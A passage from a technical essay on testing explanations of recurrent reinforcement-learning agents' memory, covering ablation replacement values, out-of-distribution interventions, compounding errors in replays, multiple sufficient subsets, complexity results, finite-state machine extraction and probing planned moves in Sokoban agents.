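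Jaunet reports that with random reductions, the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes turned away from the item it needed, went in circles or skipped items. How badly it failed depended on which elements were missing, not how many. With only the eight elements that change most, the agent nearly reached the last item before time ran out. Jaunet then hand-picked five more elements that had been active near the end of the episode when the memory was whole. With these 13 of its 32 elements, about 40%, the agent finished.

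Some random reductions succeed, which is a reason for caution about the survival game, where nobody reported trying them. The 13-element success is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a single episode, the same one the five extra elements came from. There are about 350 million ways to choose 13 elements out of 32, so someone who keeps adjusting a selection until the agent finishes may well find one that works for one arrangement of walls and items but fails on the next. Jaunet acknowledges that it would take many episodes to make sure the reduced agent isn't missing something it needs in harder situations.

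The two experiments kept almost the same number of elements, 12 and 13, although one of these is 2.3% of the memory and the other 40%. The tasks and agents differ, so the similar counts may be a coincidence, but they show how much the percentage depends on the size of the network, which a designer fixes before training. Jaunet notes that designers often make the memory large so that it won't limit what the agent can learn. A small percentage may therefore reflect the choice of a large memory more than a compact explanation.

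He suggests using reductions to find how many elements a task needs, then training a new network of that size. This could save computing power and leave analysts with fewer rows to read. But the new network would learn its own way of using its memory, so its elements would not explain the old network's decisions.

A better test needs a task in which forgetting one known fact directly affects the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget* (Beeching et al., 2019) presents a suitable one, built in ViZDoom. A fixed object at the centre of the scene is either red or green, and the agent has to collect items of the same colour. In one episode the paper shows, the memory changes sharply at step 21, when the agent first sees the object. From then on, the agent has to remember the colour whenever the object is out of view. If red and green items are equally common, an agent that has forgotten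 the colour should pick the wrong one about half the time.

An experimenter could run this agent on its selected elements, on a random subset of the same size, and on everything except the selected elements, and count the wrong-coloured items each time. If the selected elements hold the colour, the agent should do well on them and badly on the random subset. If only the selected elements hold the colour, the agent should also do badly without them.

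## What can erasing the rest of the memory prove?

To erase an element of a memory, an experimenter has to replace it with some number, because the next layer multiplies every element by a weight and adds up the results. The replacement number affects what the agent does. Jaunet and colleagues used zero in the Doom test. With a different number, the agent might have survived for a longer or shorter time on the same 12 elements.

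### What to put in an element's place

The Doom agent's last layer is simple enough to show the effect exactly. If the mask changes only what the policy reads, the score of move $m$ at step $t$ is

$$s_{t,m} = b_m + \sum_{i \in S} w_{m,i}\, h_{t,i} + \sum_{i \notin S} w_{m,i}\, c_i$$

where $w_{m,i}$ is the weight of element $i$ for that move, $b_m$ is a constant, and $c_i$ is the number that replaces an erased element. If the replacements are fixed numbers, the last sum is the same at every step. Filling 500 places this way therefore gives each move a fixed bonus or penalty, and a poor choice can tilt the agent towards one move for the whole episode.

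Suppose an element always stays between 0.7 and 0.9, averages 0.8, and has a weight of 3 for "forward". It adds 2.4 to that score on average, and its variation changes the score by at most 0.3. Setting the element to zero lowers the "forward" score by about 2.4 at every step, so the agent may stop walking forward even though it has lost very little information. Setting it to its average erases only the variation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models trained to reason, draws the same distinction between the two methods.

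The average works less well for a flag, as the right-hand column shows.

| Replacement | Element between 0.7 and 0.9 | Flag that is −1 or 1 equally often |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | far outside its range | a value it never takes |
| Average | 0.8, a typical value | 0, a value it never takes |
| Value from another episode | a typical value | a real value, but wrong half the time |
| Fitted constant | whatever changes the output least | whatever changes the output least |

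Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing part of a network. Deletion is the loss of the information the part carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the network respond as if it were in a different situation, or in one unlike anything in its training. A test of importance should measure only deletion. They therefore replace the part with a fitted constant, which they find by starting at the average and adjusting it until the reduced model's output is as close as possible to the full model's.

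The best constant does the least average damage of any replacement that ignores the current input. A random draw can't do better, because its expected damage is an average over the constants it might draw, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. Any damage beyond the best constant's must therefore be spoofing. Li and Janson measured spoofing in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences it has to complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, a constant fitted to minimize damage did 11.1% as much damage as zero, so most of the damage from zeroing was spoofing. The fitted constant did 17.7% as much damage as a value from another input and 33.0% as much as the component's average value.

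Fitting has a drawback as a test of sufficiency, because the experimenter tunes the replacements to help the subset succeed. In the formula above, tuning can only shift the five move scores. But if the masked memory also goes into the next update, 500 tuned constants act on every gate in the network, and some of the reduced agent's skill may come from them. Li and Janson found that 1,000 connections reproduced GPT-2's behaviour with 62% less error under fitted constants than under averages. They take this to show that small parts explain more than earlier tests suggested. Their comparison with a set of connections that researchers had earlier picked by hand for the same task supports them. Under fitted constants, no set of the same size had an error more than 29% lower than the hand-picked set's. Under the other replacements, even sets smaller than the hand-picked one had errors 84% to 85%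 lower, and it is hard to believe that a selection based on close study of the model would be that much worse.

### States the network never met in training

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily copying a value from another episode can create a combination that never occurs naturally. Suppose a state has two elements and always lies on or inside a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). If (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur, copying the first value of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which never occurs because it lies 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that enough swaps will produce a state outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes, meaning that each element can take any of its values regardless of the others' values.

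Erasing the rest of the memory can put the network in a state that ordinary inputs never produce. This does no harm if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But the unnatural state may activate a route through the network that ordinary inputs never use, and that route may happen to produce the expected answer.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such routes into four language models. The routes were inactive on every ordinary prompt in the test, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen then altered internal states about 1.4 million times, trying to make a model switch its answer (from "he" to "she", for example), and checked which switches disappeared when they turned the planted routes off. On the pronoun task, distance from natural states did not identify these false successes. A nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is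 guessing, and the false successes were, if anything, closer to natural states than the real ones.

Their own test forces later neurons back into the range they have in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82 or higher when a planted route pushed individual neurons out of range. In the three larger models, it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination of values was unnatural.

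It is less clear how often this happens without planting. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity, though the check can't detect the harder kind. Interventions tuned by an optimiser were more worrying, because when easily detectable routes were planted, 81% to 100% of their successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those routes. A fitted constant is also a tuned intervention, so it may carry the same risk, although Liu and Chen did not test one.

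Researchers disagree about why unnatural inputs are a problem. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) argues that when performance drops after a removal, we can't tell whether the cause was the missing information or the unfamiliar input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reply that for a given network the cause is clear, because the prediction changed when the experimenter replaced the inputs. They object instead that the network wasn't trained on such inputs, so its response depends largely on its random starting weights and its designer's settings. People expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned.

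Unfamiliar inputs can also make an explanation look *better*. Hase and colleagues searched at random for small sets of words that preserved a model's confidence in its answer. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the best sets slightly raised the confidence of ordinary models but lowered it by about 15 percentage points in models trained on masked text. Unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a subset that drives confidence to an extreme, so a search can find subsets that score well because of the masking.

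Both papers propose more training as a remedy. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods* removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, trains new networks without them, and checks whether accuracy falls. This shows whether the inputs held information that a network could not get elsewhere, but the new networks may work differently from the old one. Hase and colleagues instead train the original network on masked inputs from the start. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average, and the choice of replacement almost stopped mattering. A designer could do the same with an agent's memory, but only before the agent is in use.

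For such an agent, the practical question is whether the conclusion holds when the erased memory is replaced with something different. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) removed a group of components that made a language model add one to every sum, and the model went back to ordinary addition under all three replacements tried. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), however, the result depended on the replacement. Circuits had a small advantage on the kind of input they came from when the replacements were values from other inputs, but the advantage disappeared when the replacements were zeros.

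An experimenter can also erase only what elements carry over from earlier steps, by resetting them before the memory update, as in the fairer no-memory version of the Doom agent. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* with a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with a number for every square of the board. The researchers set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute the channel from the observation and the other channels. The recomputed values stayed closer to those in training.

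Erasing the 59 channels that seemed to hold the agent's plan cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Because the first group is larger, Taufeeque and colleagues also erased only 37 of the 59, chosen at random, and this still cut the share by 41.3%, so we can attribute the difference to the kind of channel and not just to the number.

### Errors that build up over an episode

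An erasure that carries over to the next update can also alter the elements the experimenter kept, but the damage doesn't always last. Li and colleagues ran each agent alongside a copy that started from a very slightly different state. Over 1,000 steps, the gap between the two tended to grow in untrained agents and shrink in trained ones. Applying a mask at every step prevents the memory from recovering in this way.

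Such recovery can also hide an element's importance. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines language models that pass their internal state through the same layers several times. In one model, erasing one concept during a single pass didn't make any correct answers wrong, because later passes computed the concept again. Later passes did not restore what a broader erasure removed.

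A changed action also changes what the agent sees next. An experimenter can separate these effects by running the same subset in three ways.

| Test | Memory | Observations | What can change an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with a fresh mask | from the full-memory run | recorded | elements missing at that step |
| Replay with a carried mask | updated by the masked agent | recorded | also errors that built up in the memory |
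| Live run | updated by the masked agent | caused by its own actions | also situations that its own errors led to |

The carried-mask replay is the stricter of the two, but its recording still reveals what the full-memory agent did. If an agent has to collect green items and the mask has erased the colour, the recorded view still keeps moving towards green items because the full-memory agent was walking towards them. The masked agent therefore only has to carry on in the direction it already faces, whereas in a live run it would not have this guidance.

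High agreement in a replay can also sound better than it is. Suppose a subset reaches 98% agreement and the errors are independent. The probability that a 500-step episode contains no changed decision is

$$0.98^{500} \approx 0.00004$$

or about 0.004%. The average episode contains ten changed decisions, and more than half of all episodes contain one by step 35. For an even chance of an unchanged episode, agreement would have to reach about 99.86%. Real errors aren't independent, since an agent that hesitates at one step will often hesitate at the next. If all the errors fell in one episode out of ten, the other nine would be unchanged at the same 98%. It is therefore worth reporting the share of unchanged episodes as well.

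The harm from these errors depends on how well the agent recovers. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the worst case for a program that copies an expert and gets each action wrong with probability $\epsilon$. The first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If the program never recovers, it loses the remaining $H - t + 1$ steps of an episode of length $H$, and the expected loss grows roughly as $\epsilon H^2$ while $\epsilon$ is small. With $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $H = 500$, it acts correctly for 49 steps on average and loses the other 451. The Doom game, where an agent can hit walls and live, is close to the opposite extreme.

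Self-driving research has compared recorded and live tests, using human driving as the standard instead of a full-memory agent. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found that accuracy on recorded data was only weakly correlated with driving quality in a simulator. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, found an even weaker correlation across more varied conditions. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), the policy trained only on recordings was more accurate on recorded data than two policies trained in simulators, but it failed when it had to steer. A replay is still the right test of whether a subset of memory explains one past decision, but it is poor evidence that the subset can run the agent.

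### Several subsets can each be enough

Even a perfect live run would show only that the subset is sufficient, and other subsets might be too. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) studied a network that rates beer reviews. In one review they found three groups of words, with no word in common, each enough for the network to predict a high aroma score. Presenting one group as the reason would have left out the other two.

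*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested every candidate explanation in networks small enough to list them all, and found that incompatible explanations passed the same criteria. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that different groups of neurons in larger language models could also each be sufficient, more often when the model was unsure of its answer. If the same holds for agents, alternative explanations will be most common for close decisions, which are often the ones people want explained.

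Spare capacity is one reason an agent can still perform well after part of it is erased. *How Do You Act?* (2020) switched off 30% of the first-layer units in an agent that balances a pole on a cart, and the agent performed as well as before. Some removals even improved performance, perhaps because the units had been working against each other. A subset can therefore do well alone partly because the units working against it have been removed. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports that some sets of language-model components did very well on their own, but that removing them made much less difference than removing the components its own method had picked. It suggests that redundancy and the removal of opposing components may explain this.

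*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for the kind of backups that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. It removes the main components first, then tests which others have become important. Ranking components this way scored at least 0.94 out of 1 at identifying the backups in a known case in GPT-2 small, whichever of four replacements was used for the removed components. Ranking them by removing one at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75. Someone studying a memory could similarly erase the selected subset and search again in what is left.

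### Searching backwards for sufficient subsets

Carter and colleagues designed their algorithm to find such alternatives. It works on the inputs of any model, so it can be applied to a memory vector. Let $f(S)$ be the probability of the agent's chosen action when only the elements in $S$ keep their values. The decision counts as preserved if $f(S)$ exceeds a chosen threshold $\tau$, such as 0.7. Carter and colleagues replace each of the other elements with its average value because they found that using zeros disturbed predictions more.

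1. Start with all the elements. Try masking each one in turn, and permanently mask the one whose loss leaves $f$ highest.
2. Repeat until no elements remain, keeping a list of the order in which they went.
3. Start again from nothing and restore elements in reverse order, beginning with the last one masked. Stop as soon as $f$ reaches $\tau$. The restored elements are one sufficient subset.
4. Set that subset aside and repeat the procedure on the remaining elements. Stop when those elements together no longer reach $\tau$.

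Suppose a memory has elements A to E, and the probability of turning left is 0.9 if C is present or if A and B are both present, and 0.3 otherwise. The algorithm breaks ties alphabetically, so it masks A, B, D and E without lowering the probability, then masks C last. Restoring C brings the probability back to 0.9, so C is the first subset. With C set aside, the algorithm masks D and E, then A, then B. Restoring B alone gives 0.3, and restoring A as well gives 0.9, so A and B form the second subset. D and E alone give 0.3, so the search ends.

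Working backwards matters for pairs like A and B because adding either one alone produces no gain in a search that adds one element at a time. Step 2 continues to the end, even after $f$ falls below $\tau$, because removing more elements can raise $f$ again.

Carter and colleagues prove that, with the rest of the input already masked, masking any single element of a subset takes $f$ below $\tau$. The algorithm reaches the subset by masking elements one at a time, and it next masks the element whose removal leaves $f$ highest. Since $f$ is below $\tau$ even then, it would also be below $\tau$ if any other element were masked instead. They also prove that masking all the subsets together takes $f$ below $\tau$, unless the subsets cover the whole input. The collection as a whole is therefore necessary, even when no individual subset is.

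The subsets can't overlap, so the algorithm misses some alternatives. If the agent needed B together with either A or C, the algorithm would return only one of the pairs, because it would already have removed B. For a 512-element memory, one pass takes 131,328 evaluations of $f$. This requires little compute if $f$ is a single layer, but a lot if each evaluation means playing an episode.

### Why the smallest subset is hard to find

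A subset may not be the smallest possible even if no single element can be removed from it. In the example, A and B form such a subset, but C is enough on its own. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several such standards, including an intermediate one that also requires that no *group* of elements can be removed. This stricter test matters when two elements work only as a matching pair, so that removing one changes the decision but removing both does not.

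A problem can be easy even when there are too many subsets to check. There are about $6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 12 elements from 512, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 19 million years. But for a single decision between two moves based on a weighted sum, you can sort the elements by how much each one favours the chosen move and take them from the top until the decision holds. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that a similar shortcut works for any one-layer classifier with two outputs, and that the problem becomes very hard for networks with more layers.

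*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) extends the result to continuous inputs. With fixed replacement values, the problem is NP-complete for networks built from a standard type of unit, so no known method solves every case in a manageable time as the input grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem is probably harder still if the decision has to survive *every* replacement within some range. Accepting an approximately smallest subset doesn't help in general. For a memory of $n$ elements, it is NP-hard to guarantee a subset within a factor of even nearly $n$ of the smallest size, although returning the entire memory already comes within a factor of $n$.

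The shortcut also fails for a one-layer policy if a single subset has to work at many steps. Suppose the agent needs at least one of a few elements at each step, and these elements differ from step to step. Finding the fewest elements that work for every step is then the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete. So choosing 12 elements for a whole game is harder in principle than explaining one turn.

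These hardness results concern the worst case. As Bassan and colleagues note, they don't determine how quickly an approximate method runs in practice. An analyst may well find a small subset that works, but the results are a reason to doubt any claim, made without a proof, that it is the smallest.

### A protocol for a fair test

To test a subset fairly, the experimenter first divides the episodes into three groups. The first is used to choose the subset, the second to set the replacement values and the subset's size, and the third only for the final measurements. Each episode must stay in one group, because neighbouring steps are so alike that splitting an episode would leak information between groups.

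The experimenter should mainly replace each erased element with its average, and use values from other episodes as a stricter check. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found in early trials that a resampling test was much harder to pass than one with averages. A fitted constant can serve as a third check if it is fitted without the test episodes. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, starts each constant at the average and stops adjusting it after 150 training steps without improvement on a separate validation set. To test specifically for the influence of the past, the experimenter can recompute the erased elements from the current observation, as Taufeeque and colleagues did.

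The experimenter should also make the comparisons that the Doom test left out, which are the last three runs here.

| What the agent keeps | What the run checks |
|---|---|
| Full memory | how well the agent can do |
| Selected subset | whether the subset is sufficient |
| Everything except the subset | whether the subset is necessary |
| Random subsets of the same size | whether the choice of elements matters |
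| Current observation only | whether the task needs memory |

Analysts who tried many selections should compare their best one with the best of an equal number of random subsets. Hase and colleagues allowed each explanation method about 1,000 passes through the model and found that keeping the best of many random subsets beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) repeats the whole selection procedure on data with randomly swapped labels. For an agent that has to remember a colour, the experimenter could pair similar red and green episodes, swap the labels in some pairs at random, and select a memory subset again. If the new subset scores about as well on the swapped labels as the original did on the real ones, the original score is a result of the search process.

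The study can end early if the agent does only slightly worse in the last run in the table, because there is then little for a memory explanation to explain. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) held the memory of simulated robots at its average value. Robots trained in scenes of constant appearance did only slightly worse, while those trained in randomly varied scenes did significantly worse.

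All the runs should use the same starting positions and random numbers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) did this with an intact recurrent network and damaged copies, so that any difference came from the damage. Silencing a small group of neurons stopped the network from switching between two kinds of activity, while silencing control neurons didn't.

The experimenter can then place each result on a common scale, adapted here from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). Let $m$ be any measure, such as action agreement or steps survived:

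$$F(S) = \frac{m(S) - m(\text{no past})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{no past})}$$

A subset that does everything the memory does scores 1, and one that adds nothing to the current observation scores 0. Ideally, the selected subset scores near 1 and the rest of the memory near 0. The score depends heavily on the baseline. The 12 Doom elements would score 0.23 if the agent without a past survived for 450 steps, but 0.90 if it survived for 104.

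For a claim about decisions, $m$ should be agreement with the full-memory agent, measured in both replays and live runs. If an agent with no memory already agrees 97% of the time, a subset that reaches 98% has recovered only a third of what memory contributes. Error bars should come from resampling whole episodes, because 500 steps of one game provide far fewer than 500 independent observations.

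A developer might reply that this is too much work for a debugging tool. When an agent circles in a corner, a rough subset suggests where to look, and the developer can check the suggestion by changing something and watching what the agent does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses a similar standard, under which an explanation needs only to predict behaviour or help someone control it. The Sokoban study supports this standard. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels, but they understood the others well enough to strengthen the connections that extend the agent's plans. The agent, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, then solved a 40-by-40 one.

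Debugging still needs some of the controls. If a developer erases the elements blamed for a fault, the fault may continue because other elements hold the same information. An accident investigator explaining an agent's irreversible decision needs the full test because they can't try another fix.

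## Are single memory elements the right parts to select?

All the tests so far keep or erase whole memory elements. This works if a network stores each fact in its own elements, but training doesn't force this. A network can spread one fact over many elements and use one element for several facts, which researchers call distributed coding. An experimenter can then test every subset of elements and find none that matches the fact behind a decision.

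### One fact spread over two elements

Suppose an agent has to remember whether an object was green ($f = 1$) or red ($f = -1$), and whether it has searched the left-hand room ($g = 1$) or not ($g = -1$). It stores the two facts as

$$h_1 = \frac{f + g}{2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{f - g}{2}$$

| Object | Room | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 + h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | searched | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| green | not searched | 0 | 1 | 1 |
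| red | searched | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| red | not searched | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The agent collects green items if $h_1 + h_2$ is positive and red items if it is negative, so this decision depends only on the colour. If the object was green, element 1 alone is sufficient when the agent has searched the room, and element 2 alone is sufficient when it hasn't. A subset that works in every case has to contain both elements, which is the whole memory, and this subset doesn't show that the room is irrelevant.

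The sum of the two elements is a better part to select, because it gives the colour in every row. Like any fixed weighting of the elements, the sum corresponds to a direction in the space of possible memory vectors, in this case $(1, 1)$. An experimenter can also edit the memory along this direction. Subtracting 1 from both elements turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, -1)$, which changes green to red without changing the room. Copying just one element from $(0, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$ would give $(0, 0)$ or $(1, -1)$, neither of which this agent ever produces.

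Directions can also fail to explain a decision. For example, an agent might turn left when two flags have the same sign and right when the signs differ. No weighted sum of the flags separates the left turns from the right turns, but a list of the four possible sign combinations does. Searching over directions also makes false matches easier to find, because a memory with 512 elements has infinitely many directions.

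The gates of a GRU give some reason to expect single elements to matter. They multiply each element by its own number, so the network can preserve one element while it overwrites the rest, which is harder to do for an arbitrary direction. A fact that has to last for a hundred steps may therefore end up in elements of its own, as the flags in DRLViz seemed to. Experiments are needed to find out which kind of part fits a given network.

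### How much the whole memory holds

It is possible to measure what a memory contains without dividing it into parts. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Belief states of POMDPs and internal states of recurrent RL agents*, did this for the agent's belief, its probability for each possible true state. They estimated the mutual information between the memory $h$ and the belief $b$:

$$I(h; b) = \iint p(h, b) \log_2 \frac{p(h, b)}{p(h)\, p(b)} \, dh \, db$$

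This measure is zero if the memory and the belief are independent, and it increases as one becomes more predictive of the other. A separate neural network estimates it by learning to distinguish real pairs of memory and belief from mismatched ones.

One of their tasks is a T-shaped maze. The first observation shows whether the treasure lies up or down at the far end of a 50-square corridor, and the agent must remember this until it reaches the crossroads. Across five types of recurrent network, agents whose memory held more information about the belief earned more reward, with a linear correlation of 0.82 and a rank correlation of 0.64. No network with less than 5 bits of this information reached the best possible reward.

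Choosing the correct turn takes only one bit. The other bits presumably encode the agent's position in the corridor, which affects how soon the reward comes and therefore the reward estimates that these networks learned. A complete description of such a memory would be much larger than an explanation of the turn.

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) also report, in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, that information about variables irrelevant to the task decreased during training. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to find a small explanation, but some irrelevant information can remain after the decrease. The result is therefore compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that useless early frames still influenced their agents' decisions.

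Mutual information can't be used to locate a fact in memory, because it stays the same under any reversible recoding of the memory. In the two-element example, $(h_1, h_2)$ and $(f, g)$ have the same mutual information with any belief. It also doesn't show that the policy uses the information, and neither does a probe.

### Turning a memory into a list of states

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, replace the vector with a finite list of states. Their method has six steps:

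1. Run the trained agent and record, at every step, the memory vector and the features that the network extracts from the observation.
2. Train one autoencoder on the memory vectors and another on the features. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from the code. Here every number in the code must be −1, 0 or 1, which makes it a quantised bottleneck.
3. Insert both autoencoders into the agent, so that the memory and the features pass through the codes at every step.
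4. If the agent now plays worse, fine-tune it until its action probabilities match the original's.
5. Let it play, and list every code that occurs. Each memory code becomes a state with one action, each feature code becomes an observation symbol, and a table records which state follows for each symbol.
6. Minimise the machine by merging states wherever this leaves its recorded behaviour unchanged.

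Rounding to −1, 0 or 1 has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which would normally stop the network from learning. Koul and colleagues therefore compute the gradient as if rounding left its input unchanged. Before rounding, they apply the function $1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$, which is flat around zero and so makes it easier for the network to produce 0.

They first tried tasks where the correct machine is known. In Mode Counter, the environment moves between four hidden modes and the agent has to pick the action that goes with the current one. These are the results with eight numbers in each code, where a score of 1 is perfect:

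| Version | What the agent needs | Score after insertion | Score after fine-tuning | States found | States after minimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | the current observation | 0.99 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Blind | a count of steps | 0.78 | 1 | 13 | 10 |
| Tracker | both | 0.99 | 1 | 85 | 10 |

All three match the correct machine. But with four numbers in each code, the Tracker agent stayed at 0.98, and its machine still had 50 states after minimising.

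They also tested the seven Tomita grammars, in which a network accepts or rejects strings of zeros and ones. With 16-number codes, the machines had 14 to 518 states before minimising and 2 to 11 after, with 99% or 100% accuracy. One grammar accepts a string only if it has an even number of zeros and an even number of ones. Its machine shrank from 316 states to 4, one for each combination of odd and even counts. With 8-number codes, the same grammar gave a machine that was 96% accurate but had 115 states, so a slightly inaccurate code can hide a simple rule.

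The correct machines for the six Atari games were unknown. These results are for codes of 64 numbers for the memory and 100 for the observation features:

| Game | Original score | After insertion | After fine-tuning | States found | States after minimising | Observation symbols after minimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 380 | 4 | 12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
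| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 49 | 33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 32 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 520 | 1,335 | 1,495 | 8 | 29 |

Four of the machines play as well as the original agents, but the Breakout machine loses almost half the score. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue, and the machine never does. This situation was so rare in the recordings that the autoencoders reconstructed it badly.

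The tables report scores, so they measure task performance and not action agreement.

Koul and colleagues inferred from the machines how each agent uses its memory. In Pong, the next state depends only on the observation, so they concluded that the policy needs no memory. The Freeway agent always moves up, and the Bowling agent performs a fixed sequence of actions and then repeats a loop, so both ignore the screen. In the other three games, the machines use both memory and observations.

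### What minimising hides

Some of those conclusions depend on minimisation, the last step of the method. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that minimisation merges states that mean quite different things to a person. In their Pong example, four clearly different moments of a game all lead into a single state.

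Merging states can also make an agent look more dependent on the screen than it was. Suppose an agent goes left, right, left, up, and sees a different screen at each step. In the recordings, no screen follows both "left" states, so the algorithm can merge the two without contradicting the data. The merged state then leads to "right" after one screen and "up" after another, even though the agent may have only been counting steps.

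The Boxing results fit this account. One machine had 1,274 states, none of which was a decision point (a state whose successor depends on the observation). Minimising the machine left 19 states, all of them decision points.

Danesh and colleagues therefore keep the full machine and only tidy its diagram, for example by drawing a long unbranched sequence as one arrow. They then test whether each remaining decision point matters. At each one, they remove the least-used branch, send the agent down the most-used branch instead, and play the game again. If the score holds up, the branch stays out. They studied agents for seven deterministic Atari games and three control tasks with some randomness, and these are the results for the smaller of two code sizes:

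| Task | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 4 | 0 | 404 | 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 43 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,060 |
| Pong | 0 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Seaquest | 46 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 102 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| CartPole | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 9 | 2 | −77.1 | −80.7 |
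| Lunar Lander | 195 | 184 | 180.4 | 172.2 |

All seven Atari agents could play without looking at the screen, using memory only to keep their place in a fixed sequence of actions. Agents trained with a different algorithm, R2D2, gave the same result. The agents for the control tasks needed observations. In CartPole, where the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart, two decision points were enough, one for pushing left and one for pushing right. The agent switched between them mainly according to how fast the pole was falling.

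With the larger codes, the Pong machine reached a decision point once per round, where it branched into one of three loops. The screens that led to different loops were almost identical. The branch was determined by the ball's starting position, which differs very slightly between odd and even rounds. Forcing the agent into the same loop every time left its score at 21.

Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good roads by checking whether the temperature is an odd or even number. The driver doesn't need the thermometer to choose a good road, but its reading explains why they took this one today. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that pruning can change the agent's actions. Because pruning tests task performance, it can remove the true reason for a decision without changing the score.

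Pong is also a case of overdetermination. The minimised machines suggest that the agent can play without memory, and the pruned machines show that it can play without the screen. Both can be true in a deterministic game, where either the current screen or the number of steps so far can identify the right move. Neither result establishes whether the original network relied on memory or the screen. An experimenter could test this by pairing the memory from one moment with the screen from another and checking which one determines the action.

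The approach was less successful in randomised Atari games, where different episodes produced mostly different states. Danesh and colleagues suggest that either their method needs improving or the agents had effectively memorised many separate sequences.

### Planned moves in a Sokoban agent's memory

Studies of Sokoban agents changed the memory directly. The whole board is visible in Sokoban, so an agent doesn't need its memory for anything hidden and uses it to work out a plan over several steps. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan in the memory that predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which an observer would probably take for a mistake but which gives the network more time to compute.

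*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* used probes to look for the agent's plan. The agent has three recurrent layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. For each square, one probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and another predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either probe can also predict "never". For each possible prediction, a probe computes only a weighted sum of the 32 numbers, so each prediction has its own direction in the space of those numbers. Probes that also received the eight neighbouring squares did hardly any better, which suggests that the agent stores its plan for a square at that square.

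To redirect the agent from a short route to a longer one, the researchers added the "never" direction to squares along the short route at every step, and added a direction of travel at the start of the long route. The edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe direction | Agent's route, random direction | Box's route, probe direction | Box's route, random direction |
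|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

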